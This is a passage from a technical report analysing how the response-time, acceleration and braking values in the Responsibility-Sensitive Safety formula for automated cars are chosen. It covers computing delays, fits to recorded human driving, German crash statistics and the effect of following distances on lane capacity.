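Here k = 1 + a_max,accel / a_min,brake. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with Intel's maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². Then k is 1.875, and the safe distance in metres is about:

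d = 3.3ρ² + 46.9ρ + 39.1

At Intel's response time of 1 second, this gives 89 m, as before. Near 1 second, each extra 100 ms of delay adds about 5 m, although a car at a steady 25 m/s covers only 2.5 m in that time. Most of the difference comes from the model's assumed acceleration. Without it, k is 1 and the gap at 1 second is 64 m. With the acceleration kept, a computer would have to respond in about 0.5 seconds to shorten the gap as much.

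Even with an instant response, the safe distance would be 39 m because of the difference between the two braking rates. At these rates, a car would have to respond within about 0.13 seconds to follow at 45 m, the distance given by the German half-the-speedometer rule.

### A safety score for computing hardware

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same quadratic to judge computer designs. They drove test cars from the self-driving company Pony.ai for more than 200 hours over three months and recorded how long the software took to process each frame of sensor data. Perception, which detects and interprets the objects around the car, took 74% of the response time, and it took longer when obstacles were close and densely packed.

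Their method turns the current gap into a time limit, θ, the response time at which that gap would exactly equal the safe distance. In the 90 km/h example, a gap of 100 m gives a θ of 1.2 seconds. If the computer responds sooner than θ, the gap exceeds the safe distance, and if it responds later, the gap falls short. The "safety score" is this surplus or shortfall in metres, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. In the version the researchers found most realistic, a metre of shortfall counts twice as much as a metre of surplus.

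The constant term in the appendix's simplified formula wrongly leaves out the front car's braking distance. With that constant, θ for the 100 m gap would be only 0.45 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues then replayed their road data in a simulator to compare ways of dividing the work between a car's processors. The safety score, the average delay, the 95th-percentile delay and the maximum delay were each best under a different arrangement. The researchers conclude that the usual measures mislead designers, because safety depends on how long the computer takes at the moment of danger.

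That is true of any single emergency, but RSS needs a value for ρ beforehand, because the gap must already be there when the front car brakes. The field data suggest that a car could partly solve this by assuming a longer response time in dense traffic, if nearby obstacles predict slow perception. But the car would then need its longest gaps in dense traffic, where they are hardest to keep.

### What response time has to include

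In the formula, ρ ends when the rear car is braking at a_min,brake. Timing the main processor covers only part of that period.

In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) studied the slowest responses of two self-driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. They divide reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the running time of each software module and the delays while one module waits for another. A laser scanner that produces ten frames a second can delay the start of computing by up to 100 ms. The software may also ignore a new object until it has appeared in several frames, to avoid braking for things that are not there. Requiring three frames adds another 200 ms, which increases the safe distance by about 10 m in the 90 km/h example.

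Moving data inside the car can take longer than the calculations. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed Autoware on a full-size vehicle and found an average of 522 ms from perception to decision, including 369 ms for passing messages between modules. They estimate that a different method of sharing memory would cut the average to 290 ms, though on the vehicle they replaced only the part that works out the car's position.

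Their timing leaves out the sensors and the brakes. Brakes need time to build up force, and a steady build-up over 0.2 seconds adds about as much stopping distance as 0.1 seconds of extra delay before full braking. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes a similar omission in remote driving, where measurements of video delay do not include the time between the operator's command and the vehicle's movement.

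Large AI models can make the computing delay much longer. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested several on a full-size vehicle at low speed. One model, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but the median time from camera frame to finished plan was 1.50 seconds. With DriveVA, the car failed to complete the 143 m test route in all five attempts. In the 90 km/h example, the safe gap is 91 m if only the model's computing time is counted, and 117 m if the full delay is counted.

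RSS can run as a check separate from the model. If a faster chain of sensors and software can apply the brakes without waiting for a slow model, ρ is the delay of that chain. The manufacturer must then show that the faster chain recognises every hazard that matters.

A longer gap also cannot make up for every effect of delay. In the simulations in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars completed at least 91% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but at most 8% with 200 ms. In the tests in *SWIFT* (2026), success fell more gradually, from 52% at 100 ms to under 1% at 1 second. The formula's safe distance rises smoothly over the same range because the formula covers only braking behind another car, not control of the car as a whole.

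### Planning on a remote server

Dehler and colleagues' 2026 extension of RSS includes network delay in the response time. In their system, a nearby server can plan the car's path, which saves computing power and energy on board. The car sends the server its own state and the tracks of nearby vehicles over a wireless link, and the server returns a plan.

The safe-distance formulas stay the same, but the car evaluates them with different response times: ρ_local when it plans on board, ρ_off when the server plans, and ρ_local + ρ_switch when it must return to on-board planning before responding. The last response time adds a state between safe and dangerous, which the researchers call "guarded", where the gap is too short for the server's response time but long enough for the car to switch back and respond by itself. In this state, the server keeps planning while the car starts its own planner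 at a low update rate and loads the settings for the proper response. If the gap shrinks further, the car takes over and brakes.

The researchers measured response times by making an object appear in front of a simulated car and timing the reaction, with 500 runs for each arrangement. They used the 99th percentile, which 99% of responses do not exceed. This was 0.319 seconds on board and 0.450 seconds with the server. Switching back took 54 ms on average from the guarded state and 96 ms without preparation.

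With Intel's rates at 90 km/h, these values give the following bands:

| Gap to the car ahead | State while the server is planning |
|---|---|
| 60.8 m or more | Safe |
| 57.0 to 60.8 m | Guarded |
| Less than 57.0 m | Dangerous |

A car planning on board needs 54.4 m, and using the server adds about 6.5 m if the car is to stay in the safe state. Without the prepared switch, the guarded band would start at 59.1 m and be less than half as wide.

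Before the car hands planning to the server, the published procedure checks only whether the gap is safe for ρ_local. A car 56 m behind another would pass this check, start using the server, fail both of the next checks and switch straight back.

Dehler and colleagues compared their method with two of their earlier systems in six simulated scenarios, each run ten times. With the new method, the car used the server less than with either earlier system in most scenarios, but it spent much less time in a dangerous situation while using the server. Since "dangerous" here means dangerous under RSS, the comparison favours the only system that checks RSS. The results show that the method works as intended, but they do not measure how many crashes it would prevent.

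They also made eight drives on public roads in Ulm, during which a second car deliberately created close encounters. Seven times, the test car entered the guarded state and became safe again without switching back. Six times, it went from guarded to dangerous with the on-board planner already prepared, and four times it went directly from safe to dangerous.

For these drives, the researchers set the response times at 0.789 and 0.87 seconds, which included an extra 0.3 seconds to make critical situations easier to create. They say the difference between the two values is consistent with the simulation, but it was 81 ms in the drives and 131 ms in the simulation. If switching back still took 54 ms, the guarded band was only about a third as wide as in the simulation, which may have made it easier to skip.

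Wireless links are a particular problem because their worst delay is hard to predict from their typical delay. On the model car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the Wi-Fi link that carried commands had a median delay of 3.4 ms but a 95th-percentile delay of 65.6 ms. The neural network that drove the car took only 2.5 ms.

### Average, percentile or guaranteed bound

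Even with perfect measurements, someone has to choose one number from a range. The timings that He and Shi recorded in ten-minute runs give very different gaps in the 90 km/h example, even before adding time for sensors and brakes:

| Value used for ρ | Response time | Safe gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.52 s | 64 m | 2.6 s |
| 95th percentile | 0.79 s | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| 99th percentile | 1.04 s | 91 m | 3.6 s |
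| Slowest recorded | 1.42 s | 112 m | 4.5 s |

Using the average response time for ρ is hard to defend, because RSS defines ρ as the longest time the car may take to respond. Using a percentile makes late responses rare, but choosing the percentile means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a car faces, once in 10,000 hours, an emergency stop that uses up the whole safe distance. If one response in 100 is late, and late responses occur at random, the car will respond too late about once in a million hours, which is the 2017 paper's rate of fatal accidents for human drivers. Many late responses would not kill anyone, so the two rates are not equivalent. To make late responses a thousand times rarer, in line with that paper's target for machines, the engineer would need to use the 99.999th percentile of response time, which 500 test runs cannot establish.

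Dehler and colleagues give a different argument for using the 99th percentile. Their software runs about ten times a second, so a response is late about once every ten seconds, but the next cycle begins only 0.1 seconds later and will probably be on time. Even if it is, the car may respond after 0.419 seconds instead of 0.319, which adds about 5 m to the distance it needs at 90 km/h.

Late cycles may also come in groups. In the Pony.ai data, Zhao and colleagues found that perception overran its 100 ms limit either a few times by chance or for more than 100 frames in a row. A hundred frames last ten seconds, long enough for an entire emergency. The switch-back time in the Ulm system offers even less protection against delays, because it is an average.

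As with the other numbers, choosing a low value for minimum braking leaves some reserve. Suppose an engineer uses the 99th-percentile response time in the table and sets the gap at 91 m. The car then takes 1.42 seconds to respond, the slowest time recorded, and accelerates as hard as the model allows during that time. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at about 47 km/h. Braking at 4.9 m/s² avoids the collision. If the engineer had used the average response time, the car would need to brake at 7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but not on many wet roads.

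A guaranteed maximum response time would remove the need to choose a percentile, but the slowest time measured in a test is not a guaranteed maximum, because a longer test may include a slower one. Many research vehicles use ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, and *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies systems built with it as "soft real-time", meaning they can miss deadlines.

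Engineers can instead enforce a limit on response time, for example with a separate device that brakes whenever the main computer is late. Late responses then cause unnecessary braking instead of collisions. With the limit at the 99th percentile of response times and ten cycles a second, the device would brake about every ten seconds. A longer limit means less unnecessary braking but a longer following distance, so the designer still has to choose how many late responses to tolerate.

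When time is short, the *COLA* system, by Liu and colleagues, predicts the movements of obstacles within 20 m first and the rest later. With a 125 ms deadline, the slowest response in their simulator tests was 121 ms. Journeys took about 6% longer on average with the whole system. But the 20 m limit is another chosen value, and it does not suit fast roads. At 90 km/h, even a car that responds instantly needs 39 m, so the system could postpone predicting the movements of the car ahead when its braking matters most.

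### How quickly people respond

Human response times also vary. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten drivers in a simulator took 0.76 seconds on average to begin pressing the brake pedal after the brake lights ahead came on. The 95th percentile was 1.03 seconds, and the slowest response took 1.49 seconds. The Autoware vehicle was faster on average, at 0.52 seconds, but its slowest recorded response, not counting sensor delay, was nearly as slow as the slowest driver's.

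Other sources give different figures, partly because they time different things. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports 0.6 to 0.7 seconds as typical for drivers, compared with 0.277 seconds for a student team's self-driving racing car. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives an average of 0.45 seconds, but only for the stage in which a driver who has recognised a danger decides what to do. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds from perceiving a hazard to acting in normal driving. American road designers assume 2.5 seconds, to allow for slower drivers and unexpected hazards.

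The 2-second response time Intel's library uses for human drivers is therefore longer than every response time in the simulator study, but less cautious than the road designers' figure. It is a reasonable allowance for inattentive drivers rather than an estimate of how people usually respond. Regulators who write a reaction time into law also have to distinguish between the two.

People also adjust their braking to their delay. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, researchers blocked drivers' view for 2 seconds and asked them to brake once it cleared. The drivers braked harder to make up for the lost time, and the smallest gap to the car ahead hardly changed. RSS instead combines the longest response time with the weakest permitted braking, which is too pessimistic for drivers who compensate. An automated car will brake harder after a late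 response only if its engineers program it to.

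## Values fitted to recorded human driving

Researchers can also choose the numbers using recordings of ordinary traffic. Cameras on drones or tall buildings can capture thousands of drivers, and researchers can search for the RSS values that best match the gaps these drivers leave. Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), whose members include Mobileye, set up a project to find values for its safety measures in existing US recordings. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes the aim as finding the "best representative values". Most of the difficulties with this method arise because values that represent how people drive are not necessarily safe.

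### A fit to Los Angeles drivers

In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), Huang, Elli and colleagues fitted the RSS formula to driving recorded in Los Angeles. According to Elli, the data came from three hours of drone video at two freeway locations and included more than 30,000 vehicles. The researchers identified instances of car-following and divided them into safe events and safety-critical events, in which a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or more. Only 0.15% of cases were safety-critical.

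For each trial set of the four numbers, the fit adds up the absolute differences between the RSS distance and the recorded gap at every moment of every event. A genetic algorithm searches for the set with the smallest total by repeatedly combining and altering the best sets found so far.

The researchers fitted the numbers in two ways. The first fits them to the safe events while requiring the RSS distance to be at least as long as the gaps in the critical events, so that the formula flags those gaps as too short. The second fits them to the critical events while requiring the RSS distance to be no longer than the gaps in the safe events, so that the formula does not flag those. Huang and colleagues say the method has the advantage of not depending on a large collection of crashes or near-crashes, which are hard to obtain.

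The fit to safe events gave a response time of 1.92 seconds. The researchers checked the result on the complete dataset, then replaced the 1.92 seconds with 0.5 seconds, the response time they assumed for an automated car.

The label "safe" is lenient, because a driver who follows half a second behind another car counts as safe if nobody has to brake hard during the few moments recorded. The label can also be too strict. Intel suggests 4 m/s² as the minimum braking, so a car that made exactly the proper response under Intel's values would count as part of a safety-critical event.

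The choice of what to minimise also matters. Minimising the sum of absolute differences pulls the fitted distance towards the median of the recorded gaps. Without the extra condition, the formula would therefore classify roughly half of the "safe" following as dangerous. The condition tends to raise that share by lengthening the distance. This isn't a mistake in the calculation, but it means that the fit describes a middling driver unless it is set up to describe a different one.

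### What a fitted response time measures

The fitted 1.92 seconds is close to the 2 seconds that Intel suggests for human drivers. Althoff and Lösch also use 2 seconds in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. They chose it as a compromise after reviewing braking experiments, in which drivers typically reacted after about 1 second but took 2.2 or 2.3 seconds to reach full braking.

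The table compares these response times and the shorter ones proposed for automated cars. It gives the safe gap between two cars at 90 km/h under two sets of assumptions, to show how much the gap depends on the other three numbers. One set uses Intel's acceleration and braking values. The other assumes that the rear car does not accelerate and that both cars brake equally hard.

| Response time | Where it comes from | Gap with Intel's other values | Gap with no acceleration and equal braking |
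|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Intel, and Althoff and Lösch, for human drivers | 146 m | 50 m |
| 1.92 s | Huang and colleagues, fitted to Los Angeles traffic | 141 m | 48 m |
| 1 s | Intel, for an automated car | 89 m | 25 m |
| 0.5 s | Huang and colleagues, assumed for an automated car | 63 m | 12.5 m |
| 0.3 s | Althoff and Lösch, assumed for an automated car | 53 m | 7.5 m |

Two studies can therefore find the same response time and still give gaps that differ by a factor of three. A fitted response time is useful only with the acceleration and braking values from the same fit. Combining it with Intel's rates gives a gap of 141 m, or 5.6 seconds, which few drivers in busy traffic would leave.

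The close agreement between 1.92 and 2 seconds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Experiments measure how long a person takes to brake, while the fit infers response time from how recorded gaps change with speed, since response time accounts for most of the formula's proportional increase in gap with speed. If drivers habitually stay about two seconds behind, the fit will produce a response time near 2 seconds even if they could all brake within one. The simulator drivers described earlier took 0.76 seconds on average to begin pressing the pedal.

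Suppose a driver needs 1 second to react and leaves another 0.9 seconds out of caution or habit. The fit counts all 1.9 seconds as response time, so replacing it with a computer's 0.5 seconds removes the driver's extra caution along with the slower reaction. The new value may still be safe, but the recordings no longer support it, because nobody in them drove with so small a margin.

### How German drivers compare

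UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, has measured following distances on a much larger scale. Its *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024) reports on drone recordings from 20 stretches of open motorway, ten of them accident black spots and ten chosen for comparison. UDV treats any time gap under 2 seconds as short, because the German half-the-speedometer rule corresponds to 1.8 seconds.

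The study measured about 140,000 gaps on the three-lane stretches. About 12% were under 1 second and another 26% were between 1 and 2 seconds. Short gaps were most common at 100 to 110 km/h, where 49% were under 2 seconds. The calculation below uses the data for that speed range to estimate how much ordinary driving each set of RSS values would classify as dangerous, assuming both cars travel at 105 km/h. Where a required gap falls between two whole seconds, the true share lies within the range given.

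| Values | Required gap | Time gap | Share of recorded gaps that are shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's starting values | 111 m | 3.8 s | 66 to 77% |
| Intel's values without acceleration | 82 m | 2.8 s | 49 to 66% |
| Althoff and Lösch, human driver | 58 m | 2.0 s | 49% |
| German half-the-speedometer rule | 53 m | 1.8 s | 16 to 49% |
| Koopman and colleagues, good road and a 1 g limit for the car ahead | 51 m | 1.8 s | 16 to 49% |
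| Althoff and Lösch, automated car | 9 m | 0.3 s | Under 16% |

Under Intel's values, at least two thirds of these drivers are in a dangerous situation. Researchers using the same formula can therefore reach very different conclusions about human driving. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues found few violations with the traffic data, vehicle values and response times they chose (*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*). Ahn and Kim (2022) found that RSS demands more space than safety requires, enough to affect traffic flow (*Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*).

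The recorded gaps also depend heavily on where and when the drone flies. On two-lane stretches, more than 60% of the gaps in the left-hand lane were under 2 seconds, compared with 23% in the right-hand lane, so a fitted median would be below 2 seconds in the left lane and above it in the right. UDV also found that the share of short gaps between cars rises steadily as traffic gets denser. A fit to rush-hour traffic would therefore give a shorter following distance than a fit to the same road at midday, although the brakes and the drivers' reactions are no better at rush hour.

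Following gaps also vary with vehicle type. In moderate traffic on three-lane roads, cars followed other cars by less than 2 seconds in about 30% of cases, while trucks followed cars that closely in only about 10%. A fit that pools all vehicles therefore depends on the mix of cars and trucks in the recorded traffic.

Values fitted in one country may not suit another either. In slides for an event at the US standards institute NIST, Intel's Weast, who also worked on the Los Angeles fit, lists keeping a safe distance among the implicit rules of the road and calls such rules "flexible, culturally dependent". This is a reason to repeat the fit in each country, but it also suggests that the fit reflects local custom more than the physics of stopping, which is the same everywhere.

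### Human distances with a computer's reactions

Althoff and Lösch did not fit values to human driving. They fixed the values first and then checked whether an automated car could drive at the distances people already keep. They were addressing the common complaint that if a cautious automated car leaves a long gap, other drivers will keep moving into it.

They used older American recordings from 2005, with 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on a highway. Their safe distance is the RSS formula without acceleration and with the same braking rate, 8 m/s², for both cars. They counted how often the recorded gap was shorter than this distance, first with a human response time of 2 seconds and then with 0.3 seconds for a computer:

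| Situation | Human, boulevard | Human, highway | Computer, boulevard | Computer, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in lane | 52% | 61% | 3% | 1% |
| Just after another vehicle merges in front | 48% | 79% | 11% | 14% |

The percentages leave out vehicles more than five times the safe distance from the car ahead. Because the computer's safe distance is much shorter, this excludes far more vehicles from its columns, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows. Changing the computer's response time to 0.2 or 0.4 seconds made little difference.

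Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still blend in with traffic. If their braking assumption holds, this is good evidence, because it comes from thousands of real gaps. But the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. With Intel's braking rates, even a car that responds instantly needs a gap of 39 m at 90 km/h, or 1.6 seconds, and many drivers leave less.

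Althoff and Lösch justify equal braking by arguing that most tyres grip about equally well on the same dry road and that cars have strong enough brakes to use that grip. That is reasonable for typical cars, but a gap of 7.5 m leaves very little room for exceptions. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at the modelled 8 m/s² still hits it after about 2.2 seconds, at a relative speed of about 17 km/h.

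The response time is also optimistic. Althoff and Lösch took it from their own experience with automated vehicles. The full-size vehicle running Autoware, described earlier, needed 0.52 seconds on average, not counting the time taken by its sensors and brakes.

Their data on merging are a bigger problem for any attempt to fit the values to common behaviour. Just after a merge on the highway, 42% of the gaps were less than half of the human safe distance, compared with 14% in ordinary following. Many drivers also merged into gaps that were already too short. A car cannot avoid this by following more closely, and treating the gaps after merges as normal would mean accepting some of the worst driving in the recordings. Althoff and Lösch suggest that an automated car should start widening the gap as soon as it detects a merge, but should not brake fully to restore the distance at once.

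Other researchers have studied particular manoeuvres, such as the Shanghai cut-ins described earlier, instead of all traffic. *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, calibrates RSS for ordinary following. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*, by Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022), examines overtaking. Separate fits suit RSS reasonably well, because a driver's behaviour changes with the situation. But a car's braking capability doesn't depend on the manoeuvre, so if two fits give different values for it, at least one of them is measuring something else.

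### Why recordings say little about maximum braking

Maximum braking is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate from ordinary recordings. In the Los Angeles data, only 0.15% of cases involved braking at 4 m/s² or more, which is half of Intel's value for maximum braking. If each of the 30,000 vehicles counted as one case, there would be about 45 such safety-critical events. Most of those drivers probably braked well below their cars' limit, so the hardest braking in a recording gives only a lower bound on how hard cars can brake.

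A fit tries to get around this by using the gaps instead. If drivers leave room for a hard stop ahead, their gaps might reveal how hard a stop they expect. Unfortunately, very different sets of values give the same gaps. For two cars at the same speed v, the safe-distance formula becomes:

d = ½ k a_max,accel ρ² + k ρ v + ½ (1/a_min,brake − 1/a_max,brake) v²

with k = 1 + a_max,accel / a_min,brake, as before. The gap therefore has a constant part, a part proportional to speed and a part proportional to its square. Recordings of steady following can determine at most these three quantities, but there are four numbers to find. For example, the following sets all require 56.5 m at 20 m/s and 103 m at 30 m/s, and they agree at every other shared speed too:

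| Response time | Maximum acceleration | Minimum braking | Maximum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s | 2.4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| 1.1 s | 1.8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 13.3 m/s² |

The middle row is the example from the start of the report. Nobody could tell from steady following alone whether drivers expect the car ahead to brake at 4.8 or 13.3 m/s². An ordinary car can easily brake harder than 4.8 m/s², while 13.3 m/s² exceeds even the 12 m/s² that Intel gives for modern cars.

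Moments when the two cars have different speeds help only a little to separate the sets. If the rear car travels at 20 m/s and the front car at 19 m/s, the required gaps range from 58.0 to 60.6 m. Real gaps vary far more than that between drivers, so a fit would need a great deal of data to detect the difference and would have to assume that every driver's gap follows the formula.

Elli's method searches for values within boundaries that the researchers set beforehand. If many sets of values fit the data almost equally well, the maximum braking value may depend more on those boundaries than on the recorded driving.

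Even a perfect fit to recorded driving would show only what drivers seem to allow for, not how hard a car can brake. Measurements of brakes and road friction are better evidence of that limit, so Althoff and Lösch took their 8 m/s² from friction research. Recordings are more useful for setting minimum braking, if that value is meant to describe typical drivers.

### What crash records add

Drivers could all be following too closely, so researchers need evidence of harm as well as the recorded gaps. German crash statistics appear to provide it. Police recorded too short a distance as a cause in about 39% of motorway crashes with injuries from 2017 to 2019, and in 28% of fatal ones. The share of injury crashes ranged from 34% to 47% across the five states UDV examined. Too short a distance also made up 30% of driving errors recorded on motorways in 2022, up from 20% in 2010, and has overtaken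 inappropriate speed as the leading cause.

However, these figures do not show which gap is safe. After a rear-end crash, an officer can nearly always conclude that the rear car was too close for the way its driver responded. A driver who looks away for four seconds may hit the car ahead from a distance that would satisfy most rules. To choose a value, a researcher would need the crash rate per hour of driving at each time gap, which requires measuring gaps before crashes as well as in ordinary traffic.

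In the insurers' comparison of sites, 43% of gaps in the left-hand lane of three-lane motorways were under 2 seconds at accident black spots, compared with 52% at the other sites. Short gaps alone evidently do not explain where crashes happen. This does not prove that short gaps are harmless, since crashes and short gaps both become more common in heavy traffic, and black spots may have other features that matter more.

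UDV also examined 300 descriptions of injury crashes. These are brief and may leave out details, and one crash can appear under several headings:

| Circumstance mentioned | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 32% |
| Braking because of traffic | 25% |
| Inattention | 13% |
| Collision with a stationary vehicle, without mention of a jam | 12% |
| Rear car did not brake at all | 5% |
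| Emergency braking | 4% |

The RSS formula is built around an emergency in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, but this appears to be a small part of the problem. Some of the "braking because of traffic" may have been hard, so 4% is probably too low. But many of these drivers seem to have noticed slow or stationary traffic too late, which suggests that response time matters more than how hard the front car brakes. Crash data can therefore help set a response time for human drivers, but they are of little use for an automated car, which never falls asleep and fails in different ways.

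In the same records, police cited a short distance in 300 fatal crashes on Germany's motorways over the three years. That is a serious toll, but small for a network on which more than a third of the gaps measured on three-lane stretches were under 2 seconds. Drivers must be making up for short gaps in other ways, such as by watching the traffic beyond the car in front. An automated car that copied their gaps without these other habits could be less safe.

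### Which drivers to copy

Fitting the values to common behaviour makes a car easier to predict, because people are used to the distances other drivers keep. A fit to data can also be checked in a way that a rule of thumb cannot. Elli argues that governments could use such fits to set the level of risk they want.

But common driving falls short of existing law as well as Intel's values. Althoff and Lösch quote the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. They calculate that more than half of the human drivers they studied do not keep this distance. Common driving may also fail to meet the duty of care on which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS. A regulator that adopted the median gap would in effect be replacing the treaty's standard with a shorter distance than the treaty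 allows.

The values could instead be fitted to careful drivers. Slides that Ciuffo presented in 2020 describe a step in this direction for regulation, a model of an "attentive human driver" built from a large database of ordinary traffic and general considerations about how people drive. The general considerations are necessary because traffic data have no labels for attentive drivers, so someone has to define attentive driving.

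Selecting careful drivers by their gaps would be circular, since the result would only repeat the gap used to select them. Drivers' crash histories would be better evidence, but roadside recordings do not include them. The highway section in Althoff and Lösch's data is about 640 m long, which a car at 100 km/h covers in 23 seconds. That is too little time to tell a careful driver from a careless one with a clear road.

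Another approach is to choose a higher percentile of all the recorded gaps, which needs only a small change to the fit. If gaps longer than the RSS distance count nine times as much as shorter ones when the differences are added up, the fitted distance moves from the median towards the 90th percentile. In the German data for 100 to 110 km/h, the median time gap is just over 2 seconds, or about 60 m, and the 77th percentile is 4 seconds, or about 117 m. Going from the median to the 77th percentile changes the distance by more than removing the assumed acceleration from Intel's values does.

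Long gaps don't always indicate caution. At speeds above 160 km/h, 60% of the gaps were over 4 seconds, which UDV attributes to sparse traffic. A driver 300 m behind the next car probably hasn't chosen that distance. Before calculating a percentile, a researcher has to decide when one car counts as following another. A stricter cut-off excludes more of the long gaps, so it produces a shorter "careful" gap from the same recording.

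The recordings do not establish whether the 50th, 77th or 90th percentile is careful enough. A manufacturer making that choice has a commercial reason to prefer a shorter gap, because customers may dislike a car that stays far behind the one ahead. A regulator has less reason to favour short gaps, but would still have to weigh rear-end crashes against the road space that longer gaps take up.

Crash results could show whether the chosen percentile was a good one, but only after cars have been using it. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) similarly argues that comparing the losses of whole fleets with those of human drivers can help judge automated driving over the long term, but gives weak support to a decision about whether to put the cars on the road.

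## Traffic flow when cars keep RSS distances

Following distance takes up road, so the values chosen for the four numbers also limit how many cars a lane can carry. If every car travels at speed v and keeps a gap d, each one occupies d plus its own length L. The number of cars that pass a fixed point in an hour is then:

capacity = 3600 v / (d + L)

*Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses the name "safe driving capacity" for a limit of this kind, with "safe" in the RSS sense of not sharing responsibility for an accident. The table applies the formula to cars 5 m long at 90 km/h (25 m/s):

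| Gap each car keeps | Distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds | 100 m | 860 |
| Intel's starting values | 89 m | 955 |
| Intel's values without assumed acceleration | 64 m | 1,300 |
| Two seconds | 50 m | 1,640 |
| German half-the-speedometer rule | 45 m | 1,800 |
| RSS with a 0.5 s response, no acceleration, braking of 6 and 8 m/s² | 26 m | 2,950 |

For comparison, the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, gives the maximum flow for human drivers as 2,400 cars per lane per hour, at about 85 km/h. The average gap between cars is then about 31 m, or 1.3 seconds. The manual's figure rose from 2,000 in the 1985 edition to 2,200 in 1994 and 2,400 in 2000 (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017, *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity in the context of legal standards*).

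A lane of cars that all keep Intel's distances would therefore carry about 40% as many cars as a lane of human drivers. Busy motorways carry as many cars as they do because drivers ignore official advice on following distance, some of which is at least as strict as Intel's values. According to Le Vine and colleagues, New York advises drivers to leave two seconds, while Florida and Texas advise four. If everyone in Florida followed that advice, a lane would carry fewer cars than under Intel's values.

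Slowing down barely increases the number of cars a lane can carry. With Intel's values, capacity peaks at about 1,090 cars an hour, at 41 km/h. If 10 percent more cars arrive than the lane can carry at 90 km/h, they all have to slow to about 62 km/h to fit. The capacity limit doesn't matter on a quiet road, because a lane with 600 cars an hour has room for every car to keep a distance of 89 m.

For some years most cars on the road will have human drivers, so the effect will be smaller. If human drivers can sustain 2,400 cars an hour at 90 km/h and one car in ten keeps Intel's distance, capacity falls to about 2,080. If half the cars keep Intel's distance, it falls to about 1,370. If that half instead used the values in the last row of the table, capacity would rise to about 2,650.

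### What a small crash risk buys

Le Vine and colleagues used a safe distance that matches the RSS formula without the assumed acceleration, though they did not call it RSS. They started from an American legal rule, "assured clear distance ahead", which requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. With a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking rates of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8.6 m/s² for the front car, they found a capacity of 1,893 cars an hour at 113 km/h.

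They then estimated how much capacity a designer gains by accepting some risk. They took the spread of braking rates from 34 emergency stops by one model of car on dry test surfaces, and drew ten million random pairs of rates for the two cars. Both cars brake as hard as they can, and the risk is the chance of a collision if the front car makes an emergency stop:

| Accepted chance of a collision | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour at 113 km/h |
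|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.69 s | 4,108 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.62 s | 4,426 |
| One in 100 | 0.54 s | 4,953 |
| One in two | 0.40 s | 6,153 |

Accepting a hundred times the risk, from one in a million to one in 10,000, raises capacity by only 8 percent. On these figures, a designer has little reason to take the extra risk. Capacity rises much more, from 1,893 to over 4,000, when the safe-distance formula assumes that the rear car can use almost all of its braking ability.

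In this table, each reduction in risk requires little extra distance between cars because the test cars braked consistently. The standard deviation of their deceleration was only 0.2 m/s², and Le Vine and colleagues acknowledge that other car models, worn tyres and hot brakes would widen the spread. With a wider spread, each reduction in risk would require more extra distance.

Keeping braking comfortable also reduces capacity. If passengers must never feel braking harder than on a high-speed train, about 0.5 m/s², capacity at 113 km/h falls to 132 cars an hour. Hasuo's reading of minimum braking as a comfortable rate is therefore practical only if fairly hard braking counts as comfortable.

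A stricter reading of the legal rule has a similar effect to removing the limit on maximum braking. Under this reading, the rear car must be able to stop for debris that it cannot see until the car ahead drives over it. At a risk of one in a million, this requirement cuts capacity from 4,108 to 1,367 cars an hour.

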